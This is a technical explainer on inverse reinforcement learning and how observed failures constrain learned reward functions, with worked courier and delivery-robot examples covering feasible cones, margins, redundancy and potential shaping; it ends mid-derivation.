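# Failure-avoidance constraints and the identifiability of learned reward functions

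## Why behaviour does not determine a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a helicopter pilot or an animal. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns each state and action a number for how good it is. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and engineers have since used IRL for tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these factors.

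Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The true reward (the one the demonstrator has) is identifiable if the data determine it, either exactly or up to changes that do not matter for the purpose at hand. Observed failures can narrow the candidates. Each adds a failure constraint, which requires a candidate reward to score the failure below a success. How much a constraint can narrow the candidates depends on which ones good behaviour has already ruled out.

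### Decision processes and the value of a policy

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

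Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward, or at least receives it, and looks for an optimal policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from the policy.

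It helps to separate what a policy does from how good that is. The occupancy measure d records what it does, as the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Now write the rewards as a vector in the same order. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of r(s, a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a). Multiplying by γ^t, adding over t and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

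r·d = (1 − γ) × (value of the policy).

A policy's value is the inner product of reward and occupancy, up to a fixed factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, omit the factor, so the value equals the inner product. They point out that evaluating a policy then splits into finding the occupancy d, which does not involve the reward, and taking the inner product, which is linear in the reward.

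An agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there, so some lists of shares are not achievable. For each state, this condition is a linear equation in d, and no share can be negative. The achievable occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and finding an optimal policy means finding a point in the polytope that is furthest in the direction r.

When there are too many states to list, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, or whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations μ are the expected discounted totals of these features, and its value is w·μ. For a given w, the policy's value therefore depends only on the k numbers in μ.

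### The inverse problem and its degenerate answers

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem of inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They considered the case where the learner is given the demonstrator's whole policy, and the more realistic case where it is given only a finite set of trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions. In both cases they found that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy.

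The simplest degenerate solution is a reward that is zero everywhere. If r = 0, then r·d = 0 for every achievable d, so every policy is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward c, because the shares in d add up to 1 and so r·d = c for every policy. Normalising the reward rules out only some of these solutions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward but still allows the reward that spreads the total evenly over all states and actions.

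More demonstrations do not resolve the ambiguity either, because it does not come from sampling error. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) stress in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards fit any number of demonstrations, and that even exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy does not determine the true reward.

### The feasible set as a cone

Since the data cannot single out one reward, theorists study the whole collection of rewards that fit. For an optimal demonstrator with occupancy measure d_E, this feasible set contains every r such that

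r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every achievable d.

The condition on r is that no achievable behaviour earns more than the demonstrator's, d_E. Each alternative d contributes one linear inequality, which restricts r to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. If r satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of r, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. The rewards that satisfy them all therefore form a convex cone, called the normal cone at d_E.

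Two dimensions are enough to see the shape. Take a delivery robot whose reward has two features, deliveries made and care taken around pedestrians, and suppose the achievable feature expectations fill a four-sided region with these corners:

| Policy | Deliveries | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless | 4 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 3 |
| Demonstrator | 3 | 2 |

A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, so it is enough to compare the demonstrator's policy with the other three. It does at least as well as the reckless policy when 3w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 4w₁, that is, when w₁ ≤ 2w₂. Comparison with the timid policy gives w₂ ≤ 3w₁, and comparison with the idle one adds no further constraint. If the weights are drawn as arrows from the demonstrator's corner, those that satisfy both conditions fill the wedge between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3), which are perpendicular to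 the two edges meeting at that corner. The demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal for a wide range of weights, from those that make a unit of deliveries worth a third as much as a unit of care to those that make it worth twice as much.

The wedge of weights that make the demonstrator optimal is wider at a sharper corner of the region. On an edge between corners, the wedge narrows to a single ray. Strictly inside the region, only w = (0, 0) makes the demonstrator optimal.

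When every state and action has its own reward, the cone has more dimensions. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes its two components. The first is potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The second comes from the inequality constraints that bind for the demonstrator. In an ordinary MDP, the only inequality constraints are that the share of time spent on each state and action cannot be negative, and they bind at exactly those states and actions the demonstrator never uses. So, apart from shaping, a feasible reward is a list of penalties on things the demonstrator never did. These penalties can be any size, including zero, so we can't tell from a driver who never leaves the road how bad leaving it would be.

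### Rules for picking one reward

A learning algorithm usually has to return a single reward, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell suggested the maximum-margin approach, which takes the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes their version as maximising the gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and that of the next-best action, summed over all states, with a preference for small rewards. Abbeel and Ng apply the same idea to whole policies. Their algorithm keeps a list of the policies it has found so far and looks for the weights w, of length at most 1, that allow the largest t such that w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for each policy j on the list, where μ_E and μ_j are the feature expectations of the demonstrator and of policy j. It then trains an optimal policy for those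 weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

When the delivery robot's demonstrator is compared with the three rival corners, the maximum-margin weights are (0.6, 0.8), which score the demonstrator exactly 1 higher than both the reckless and the timid policy. The rule returns these weights whether the true ratio is 2 to 1 or 1 to 3. It is a sensible way to break the tie, but the rule, rather than the robot's behaviour, selects these weights from within the wedge.

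Maximum-entropy methods change the assumption about the demonstrator instead. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random distribution over trajectories whose average feature totals match the demonstrations. In the basic form that Arora and Doshi set out, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. A later form assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This gives a softmax policy, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of rewards and bonuses from taking that action in that state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that dynamic discrete choice models from econometrics give the same policy, although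 econometricians attribute the randomness to private shocks to the agent's tastes.

For a demonstrator who follows a softmax policy with temperature 1, action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. If the demonstrator takes one action twice as often as another in the same state, their Q values differ by log 2, or about 0.69. Constant rewards are also ruled out unless the demonstrator takes all actions equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this point to argue against the common impression that rewards in an MDP can never be identified. The correction is fair, but the extra information is only as reliable as the model of the demonstrator's mistakes. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so no finite reward exactly fits a demonstrator who never errs.

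Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over rewards. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) started from a prior and updated it with a likelihood proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)) for each observed action, where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β is the demonstrator's assumed reliability. The learner can then report the average reward under the updated distribution or use the distribution's spread to represent uncertainty. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour get the same likelihood, so their relative probability remains the same as in the prior.

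More recently, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposed a way to select a reward without modelling mistakes. It uses the centroid of the feasible set, roughly its average member, so that the reward can be used in new environments. This requires a bounded set and a way of weighting its members, because an unbounded cone has no average. Here too, the choice among feasible rewards depends on something other than the demonstrations.

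### Preferences between two outputs

For language models the problem usually takes a one-step form. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole output y, and the episode ends there, so discounting plays no part. Instead of a demonstration the learner has a preference pair: two outputs to the same prompt and a judgement, often from a human rater, of which is better. With a reward linear in features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), a preference for y₁ over y₂ means

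w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)) ≥ 0.

A preference pair gives the same kind of inequality as in the feasible set, but it compares only two outputs, whereas an optimal demonstration compares the demonstrated behaviour with every achievable alternative. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and a rater prefers an output that scores (2, 1) to one that scores (1, 3). The pair rules out every weight vector w with w₁ < 2w₂ and leaves the other half of the plane, including vectors with a negative weight on brevity.

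In practice, most learning methods replace the inequality with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rater prefers y₁ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))). As with maximum entropy, repeated judgements then give the size of the reward difference as well as its sign, provided raters' errors follow this model. Neither the inequality nor the Bradley–Terry model determines the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same number to the rewards of all outputs for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged.

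### What it means to recover the reward

How much of this ambiguity matters depends on the aim, and there are three that the literature does not always keep apart.

The most demanding goal in reward learning is to recover the exact reward function. Behaviour alone cannot identify it under any of the usual assumptions about the demonstrator, because some changes to the reward function, such as potential shaping, do not affect what the demonstrator does.

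A more reasonable aim is to recover the reward up to changes that preserve the ranking of all policies from best to worst. Skalse and Abate prove that this is possible in the limit of unlimited data if the demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy, or the softmax rule that Ramachandran and Amir used, and the learner knows the environment and how noisy the demonstrator is. It is generally impossible if the demonstrator is optimal. The data then determine at most which policies are optimal, and only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action, including ties. In the delivery robot example, weights (1, 1) and (1, 2) both rank the demonstrator's policy first, but (1, 1) scores the reckless policy above the timid one, 4 to 3, and (1, 2) scores it below, 4 to 6. The demonstrations therefore do not determine which of these two imperfect policies is worse.

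The least demanding aim is to learn a policy with low regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. A learner can do this without knowing the reward. Abbeel and Ng proved as much relative to the demonstrator. If a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner does not need to know which of those vectors is the true one. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. They guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's, so regret is low only if the demonstrator was good.

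It also holds only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. People often want a reward function, rather than just a policy, so that they can use it in another environment, where the ambiguity returns. Skalse and Abate show that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, then a reward learned under one transition function can have the wrong optimal policies under another, however slight the difference between the two. Two rewards that no demonstration could distinguish in the first environment can even make opposite behaviours optimal in the second. In all but trivial environments, changing the discount factor can also give the learned reward the wrong optimal policies.

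## How an observed failure becomes a constraint and what it rules out

Suppose a courier's routes have two features, the number of packages delivered and the number of vases broken. The dispatcher's true reward is θ₁ for each package plus θ₂ for each broken vase. The learner has to infer the weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂), which play the same role as w did for the delivery robot. It has data on a successful route E, which delivered three packages and broke no vases, so its features are (3, 0). It knows that E was better than an idle route with features (1, 0), but not whether E was the best route available. The courier then returns from a route F with features (5, 2), and the dispatcher calls F a failure.

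What the learner can conclude about θ depends on what the dispatcher means by that.

### Worse than a known success

The dispatcher may mean that F was worse than E. A candidate reward must then satisfy

θ·(μ_E − μ_F) ≥ m,

where μ_E and μ_F are the feature expectations of the two routes and the margin m is the smallest gap allowed between their rewards. With m = 0, the weights that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The boundary is perpendicular to the difference vector u = μ_E − μ_F. For the courier u = (−2, −2), so the condition is −2θ₁ − 2θ₂ ≥ 0, or θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0.

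The constraint takes the same form in other settings. If every state and action has its own reward, occupancy measures replace feature expectations and the condition becomes r·(d_E − d_F) ≥ m. For language models, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the embeddings of two outputs. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text.

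μ_F should be an average over many days if the dispatcher is judging how the courier drives, because a careful driver sometimes breaks a vase through bad luck. If the dispatcher is judging only what happened that day, μ_F should be the day's totals. Both routes should start from the same place, or u will partly reflect where they began.

A half-space also requires a second trajectory to compare with the failure, and not all feedback includes one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a trajectory and a change to it, so a person who finds fault with a route also provides a better one. A rating is a number attached to a single trajectory, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

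*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that people praise or punish a trajectory by comparing it with the one they expected. Praise then means that the trajectory was at least as good as expected, and punishment means that it was at most as good. To allow for mistakes, the paper uses the Bradley–Terry model for the probability of praise, with the reward difference multiplied by the person's reliability. The resulting constraint depends heavily on what the person expected. If the dispatcher expected E, punishing F implies that a broken vase lowers the reward by at least as much as one package raises it. If the dispatcher expected the idle route, the condition is −4θ₁ − 2θ₂ ≥ 0, so a broken vase lowers the reward by at least as much as two packages raise it. The learner usually has to guess which trajectory the dispatcher expected.

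### Not optimal

If no success has been recorded, the dispatcher may call F a failure only because the courier could have done better. In that case, some achievable route scores higher than F, but the learner is not told which. Each alternative route π defines a half-space, θ·(μ_π − μ_F) > 0, and θ must lie in at least one of them. This restricts θ to a union of half-spaces, whereas several comparisons with known successes would restrict it to an intersection.

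An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, which means that the average of two members is also a member. A union need not be. Suppose that E, F and the idle route are the only routes available:

| Weights | E | Idle | F | Is F optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 9 | 3 | 7 | No |
| (−3, 5) | −9 | −3 | −5 | No |
| Their average, (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Both original rewards are consistent with the label, one because E beats F and the other because the idle route beats F, but their average is not. The set of consistent rewards is therefore not convex, which is a practical problem because linear programming, the standard tool for optimising under linear inequalities, needs a convex set.

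The label "not optimal" also rules out little, because it excludes only the rewards that would make F optimal. If F lies strictly inside the achievable region, only the zero reward does that, so the learner gains almost no information from the label. Labelling the same F as worse than E would rule out half of all reward directions.

Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a softer approach. They start from the half-spaces of weights that would make the actions in a failed grasp optimal. They compare the vectors perpendicular to the boundaries of this region with the corresponding vectors for the learner's current policy, and make a reward less probable when the two sets are similar, without excluding the region itself. This suits their data because, as they observe, a failed grasp usually differs from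 a successful one only at a few critical points, often in the last few steps. A rule that treated every action in a failure as a mistake would therefore penalise a lot of good movement.

### Forbidden

The dispatcher may also mean that routes like F must never be taken. If the prohibition is part of the reward, F has to score below every permitted route, and the learner can add one half-space for each permitted route. The idle route is permitted, so the vase penalty must be at least the reward for two packages, which is a stricter requirement than the comparison with E alone gives.

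But the prohibition may come from a rule unrelated to the reward, such as a condition of the company's insurance. A dispatcher with weights (1, −0.5) values F at 4 and E at 3, but might still forbid F. Adding the half-space θ·(μ_E − μ_F) ≥ 0 would then exclude the true reward.

### Counting the reward directions that remain

Below, "failure" means worse than E. Multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of routes, so only the direction of θ matters. With two features, a range of directions is an angle.

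Comparing E with the idle route requires θ₁ ≥ 0, which leaves a 180° range of directions. Adding F also requires θ₂ ≤ −θ₁, which narrows the range to the 45° between (0, −1), where only vases matter, and (1, −1), where the penalty for a vase equals the reward for a package. The table adds two more failures in turn.

| Comparison | Difference vector | What it requires | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
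| E over idle (1, 0) | (2, 0) | A package is not a bad thing | 180° |
| E over F (5, 2) | (−2, −2) | A vase costs at least 1 package | 45° |
| E over (4, 3) | (−1, −3) | A vase costs at least ⅓ of a package | 45° |
| E over (6, 1) | (−3, −1) | A vase costs at least 3 packages | About 18° |

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes constraints of this kind as splitting the space of possible weights equally, which is true of the whole space but not of the part that earlier constraints have left. Here F removes three quarters of the remaining directions, the failure at (4, 3) removes none, and the failure at (6, 1) removes about three fifths.

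Each constraint can also be stated in ordinary words as an exchange rate between features. For this reason, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), a paper on robots that teach people how the robots behave, treats each half-space as a separate item of knowledge. One of its lessons covers the penalty for driving through mud.

### The same geometry for good behaviour

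Half-spaces came into this field through good demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach a task. What they call the behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator who follows it. Following Ng and Russell, they write it as an intersection of half-spaces,

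w·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) ≥ 0,

with one for each state s, each optimal action a and each alternative b. Here μ^(s,a) is the expected discounted feature total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Their example is a grid of six cells, one grey and the rest white, with the goal in the top left corner. The weights are w₀ for a white cell and w₁ for the grey one, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the top right corner, the short way to the goal goes through the grey cell, but the policy takes the long way round. For this to be optimal,

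w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀, or w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. All the other comparisons together add only w₀ ≤ 0. In other words, entering a white cell is no benefit, and entering the grey cell costs at least 2.539 times as much.

A single demonstration can be much less informative than the policy it comes from. In Brown and Niekum's example, a demonstration starting in the top right corner would give the whole equivalence class, but one starting in a different cell establishes only that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white.

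The route through the grey cell serves as the failure here, but nobody took it, so the learner computes the route's features from a model of the environment. An observed failure provides the difference vector directly, which is useful when there is no such model.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a stricter definition of "behavioural equivalence". There, an unknown reward is added to the known reward of each task, and two unknown rewards are equivalent only if they give the same optimal policies in every possible task. Only rewards that differ by a constant meet this condition. Under the looser definition, the weights (−1, −3) and (−1, −30) in Brown and Niekum's grid belong to the same class because both make the same policy optimal in that one environment.

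### When a failure adds nothing

The failure at (4, 3) was the worst of the courier's routes so far, with three vases broken, and it had no effect on the range. A result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma explains why. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the difference vectors of the constraints already in place, all with zero margin, and let u be the difference vector of a new one. The new constraint adds nothing exactly when

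u = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0.

One direction is easy. If u is such a combination, then θ·u is the same combination of the numbers θ·uᵢ. For a reward that satisfies the earlier constraints, every θ·uᵢ is nonnegative, so θ·u is too.

The other direction follows from the fact that the non-negative combinations of u₁, …, uₙ form a closed convex cone. If u lies outside this cone, a hyperplane through the origin separates the two. Its normal vector θ, pointing to the cone's side, satisfies θ·uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and θ·u < 0. This θ is a reward that the earlier constraints allowed and the new one excludes.

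For the courier, (−1, −3) = 1·(2, 0) + 1.5·(−2, −2), so the failure at (4, 3) is redundant. The failure at (6, 1) is not redundant, because (−3, −1) = −1·(2, 0) + 0.5·(−2, −2) has a negative coefficient. This failure excludes, for example, the reward weights (1, −2), under which E scores 3, the idle route and F each score 1, and the route (6, 1) scores 4.

Whether a constraint is redundant depends on the other constraints in the set. Without the comparison between E and the idle route, the failure at (4, 3) would have excluded weights such as (−2, 1), which rank E above F but below (4, 3).

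With positive margins, the test needs one more condition. If u is a non-negative combination of the earlier vectors, the earlier constraints already guarantee a gap at least as large as the same combination of their margins. The new constraint is redundant if its own margin is no larger than that combination.

With many features, finding the coefficients by eye is impractical, so Brown and Niekum use linear programming. They remove a constraint, then search for weights that satisfy the rest but violate the one removed. If no such weights exist, they discard the constraint. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for declared limits on a demonstrator's suboptimality. A new demonstration narrows the set of possible rewards exactly when some reward still in the set would make the demonstrator more suboptimal than declared.

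If the learner knows that E is optimal and knows its feature expectations exactly, a zero-margin constraint that requires E to score at least as high as F adds no information, however bad F was. The feasible set for an optimal demonstrator already requires θ·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0 for every achievable μ, and F is achievable because the courier did it. A strict inequality would further exclude only the rewards that score E and F equally, including the zero reward.

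Failures are therefore more informative when the success is good but not known to be optimal, as in the courier's case. They can also help when the learner has seen the demonstrator in only a few states or has no model for working out the alternatives.

### Contradictory and mistaken labels

The same algebra can detect labels that contradict each other. A set of strict zero-margin constraints has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of the difference vectors, with at least one positive coefficient, adds up to zero. Suppose the dispatcher mistakenly marks a route (3, 1) as better than E. The difference vector is (0, 1), and (2, 0) + (−2, −2) + 2·(0, 1) = (0, 0), so no reward satisfies all three strict inequalities. If the inequalities allow ties, only the zero reward satisfies them.

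A wrong label that is consistent with the other constraints is more dangerous than one that contradicts them, because it can remove the true reward undetected. Narayan's work lowers the probability of rewards that violate a constraint instead of removing them. It models a person's beliefs about a robot's reward with a particle filter, a set of candidate weight vectors that each have a probability. After a new constraint, all candidates on the correct side of its boundary get the same likelihood. On the wrong side, the likelihood falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, so a candidate that only just fails can regain probability later.

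The learners in that study were people who watched a robot make mistakes in small grid worlds, for example while delivering a package by taxi and avoiding mud, and corrected its route. Narayan found that those who reasoned about the robot's rewards, much as an IRL algorithm would, best predicted what it would do. This is some support for modelling human learners with half-spaces, although the model assumes that people reason more consistently than most do.

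### Which failures are informative

A constraint is most useful when its boundary passes close to the true reward, since it then excludes rewards that are nearly right. Let θ* be the true weights. The angle α between θ* and the boundary is given by

sin α = θ*·u / (|θ*| |u|).

The numerator is the true gap in reward between the success and the failure, so a small angle means the gap is small relative to the length of the difference vector. If the dispatcher's true weights are (1, −4), E scores 3 and the failures compare as follows.

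| Failure | True reward | Gap below E | Length of u | Angle from the true reward to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | −8 | 11 | 3.2 | 58° |
| (5, 2) | −3 | 6 | 2.8 | 31° |
| (6, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 4° |

The more disastrous the route, the less it narrows the range. Almost any sensible reward would rank (4, 3) below E, but (6, 1) was a close call that only someone who cares a lot about vases would reject.

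Closeness in reward is what matters, and two routes can be close in other ways. A failure at (3, 1) is the success with one accident added, so it is closer to E in its features than any route in the table. But its boundary is 76° from the true reward, because it shows only that breaking vases is bad. Near-identical pairs of this kind, like the failed grasps that Xie and colleagues recorded, help identify which feature caused the failure, but they may reveal little about how much that feature matters compared with the others.

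The difference vector also has to point in a new direction. A failure at (9, 2) has the difference vector (−6, −2), which is twice the vector for a failure at (6, 1), so a learner that already has one of these failures learns nothing from the other.

The limit is more serious in the courier's case, because no route can break fewer vases than E did. Comparisons that put E above some failure can therefore raise the minimum penalty for breaking a vase but never set a maximum. The reward (0, −1), under which deliveries are worth nothing, is consistent with all of them. To set a maximum, the learner needs a case where breaking a vase was worthwhile. Suppose the dispatcher prefers a route (8, 1) to E, which is now the failure because it was too cautious. The difference vector is (5, 1), so the penalty for a vase is at most the value of five packages, and the range of possible reward directions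 shrinks from about 18° to about 7°.

A teacher who knows the true reward can choose comparisons that narrow the remaining set of weights. In 2012 Cakmak and Lopes proposed picking the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of this set, which they estimated by random sampling. Brown and Niekum pick demonstrations that together cover all the non-redundant half-spaces. They compared the two methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Even with ten million samples, the volume method chose an average of 8.5 state-action pairs, took almost three hours and left the learner with a wrong action in 19% of states. The half-space method chose an average of 17.2 pairs, took about a second and left a wrong action in 0.7% of states. These were good demonstrations rather than failures, but the result suggests that counting distinct boundaries works better than measuring volume.

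A learner that models how a teacher chose the examples can infer more about the reward than the half-spaces alone imply. Brown and Niekum's version of Bayesian IRL gives higher probability to rewards under which the teacher's examples would have been a good choice. If a dispatcher valued a vase at four packages and could show any failure, (6, 1) would be a better choice than (5, 2). Seeing only (5, 2) would therefore be some evidence that the dispatcher values a vase at less than four packages. This inference depends on the dispatcher having chosen carefully, but most real failures are accidents.

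### What a larger margin changes

If the learner is free to rescale rewards, requiring a larger margin between the success and the failure does not make the failure more informative, because the learner can meet the margin by scaling up the reward.

Suppose θ satisfies θ·uᵢ ≥ m for every constraint i, with m > 0. If the margin increases to M, the vector (M/m)θ satisfies (M/m)θ·uᵢ ≥ M for every i and points in the same direction as θ. Every reward direction that was possible before is therefore still possible. This is also true when only the failures get a larger margin, because multiplying θ by the largest ratio of new to old margin satisfies every constraint.

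For example, the weights (1, −1.5) just meet a margin of 1 between E and F. They don't meet a margin of 10, but (10, −15) do, and they rank all routes in the same way. Even a reward that weights a vase 1.001 times as heavily as a package can meet a margin of 1, with weights (500, −500.5).

Patel and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the constant in a maximum-margin constraint is arbitrary and can be rescaled together with θ. A set of weight vectors can shrink without losing any directions, so their theorem that failure constraints shrink the feasible set does not by itself show that the constraints rule out any direction of θ.

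Moving from a zero margin to a positive one excludes only the zero reward and the directions on the boundary, where the success and the failure tie.

The margin starts to matter once the length of θ is limited. Suppose θ has length at most 1 and E must still be at least as good as the idle route.

| Margin between E and F | Directions left | Minimum cost of a vase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 1 package |
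| 1 | About 24° | About 2.2 packages |
| 1.5 | About 13° | About 4.3 packages |
| 2 | One | Packages are worth nothing |
| More than 2 | None | |

With a margin of 2, the only remaining reward is (0, −1), and with any larger margin the set is empty. The data are the same in every row, so the set shrinks only because the margin grows, not because the learner has more evidence about the reward. The true weights (1, −4), scaled to length 1, give a gap of only about 1.46 between E and F, so a margin of 1.5 already excludes them.

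Kim and colleagues limit the size of rewards in a different way, by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to 1. They also prove that margins between pairs of demonstrators add up along a chain. If A beats B by at least 0.3 and B beats C by at least 0.4, then A beats C by at least 0.7, so the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.7. Under their normalisation, no two policies can differ by more than 1, so no reward satisfies a chain whose margins total more than 1.

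A margin has a clear meaning when part of the reward is known in fixed units. If the dispatcher earns 1 for each package, then θ₁ = 1 and the constraint on F becomes −θ₂ ≥ 1 + m/2. With a margin of 2, each vase must lower the reward by at least as much as two packages raise it, and rescaling cannot change this because θ₁ is fixed. The known task rewards in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fix the scale in the same way. When no known reward fixes the scale, choosing a margin means choosing the size of θ, and that choice needs a justification other than the failure itself.

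### Why failures never single out one reward

More failures in new directions can narrow the range of rewards as much as one likes. If there are at least two features and each failure has a strictly lower true reward than its success, a finite number of failures never narrows the range to a single direction.

Each constraint on the weight vector θ is a strict inequality θ·uᵢ > mᵢ, with mᵢ ≥ 0. Let θ₀ be any common solution. Each constraint then has positive slack sᵢ = θ₀·uᵢ − mᵢ. Adding a vector h to θ₀ changes the left side of constraint i by h·uᵢ, whose size is at most |h| |uᵢ|. So if |h| is smaller than sᵢ/|uᵢ| for every i, all the constraints still hold. Because there are finitely many constraints, the smallest of these ratios is positive. Every weight vector within that distance of θ₀ is therefore also a solution, which is what it means for the set of solutions to be open.

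With two or more features, h can be perpendicular to θ₀, and adding it then changes the direction of the reward. With one feature, there are only two directions, positive and negative, and a single failure can rule one out.

For the courier with true weights (1, −4), the failure at (6, 1) leaves the least room for the weights to change. The gap is 1 and the difference vector has length 3.16, so the weights can move a distance of about 0.32, the ratio of the two, in any direction without reversing the comparison. Weights such as (1, −3.7) and (1, −4.3) therefore also satisfy all the comparisons in which E scored higher. A closer failure would reduce this distance but could not make it zero.

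Unlike a failure, a tie can determine the exact trade-off between vases and packages. If the dispatcher were indifferent between E and a route (7, 1), then 4θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, and one vase would cancel out exactly four packages. Brown and Niekum describe how good demonstrations can produce such ties. If a demonstrator takes two different optimal actions in the same state, each has to be at least as good as the other, and the two inequalities combine into an equation.

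With k features, such an equation still leaves a (k − 1)-dimensional space of weights. But that space has zero volume, so a method that measures uncertainty by volume will compute zero remaining uncertainty. In one of Brown and Niekum's grids, the volume method stopped for this reason before anyone had shown the learner what to do in the top right cell.

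## What failure constraints cannot distinguish

The courier's reward had only two weights, and failures in new directions could keep narrowing the range of possible rewards. But when every state and action has its own reward, some differences between candidate rewards change the values of the success and the failure by the same amount, so comparing them never reveals those differences, however many failures the learner collects.

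### Potential shaping

Suppose a courier's van is either in town or at the depot, with a bridge between them. In either place, the courier can stay or cross the bridge. Staying in town, where the courier delivers packages, earns a true reward of 1 per step. Everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Potential shaping gives each state s a potential V(s), which can be any number, and replaces the reward with

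r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average potential of the next state. In effect, the agent pays γV(s′) to enter a state and gets V(s′) back one step later, which is worth the same after discounting. With a potential of 2 in town and 0 at the depot, the rewards change as follows.

| Action | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in town (deliver) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
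| Cross from town to depot | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross from depot to town | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

For a courier who starts in town, delivering forever has a value 10 higher than crossing back and forth forever under both rewards, even though the shaped reward looks wrong because it scores leaving town higher than delivering. Shaping raises the value of delivering forever from 10 to 12 and the value of crossing back and forth forever from 0 to 2.

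### Why comparisons cannot detect it

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted total of what shaping adds is, on average,

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀).

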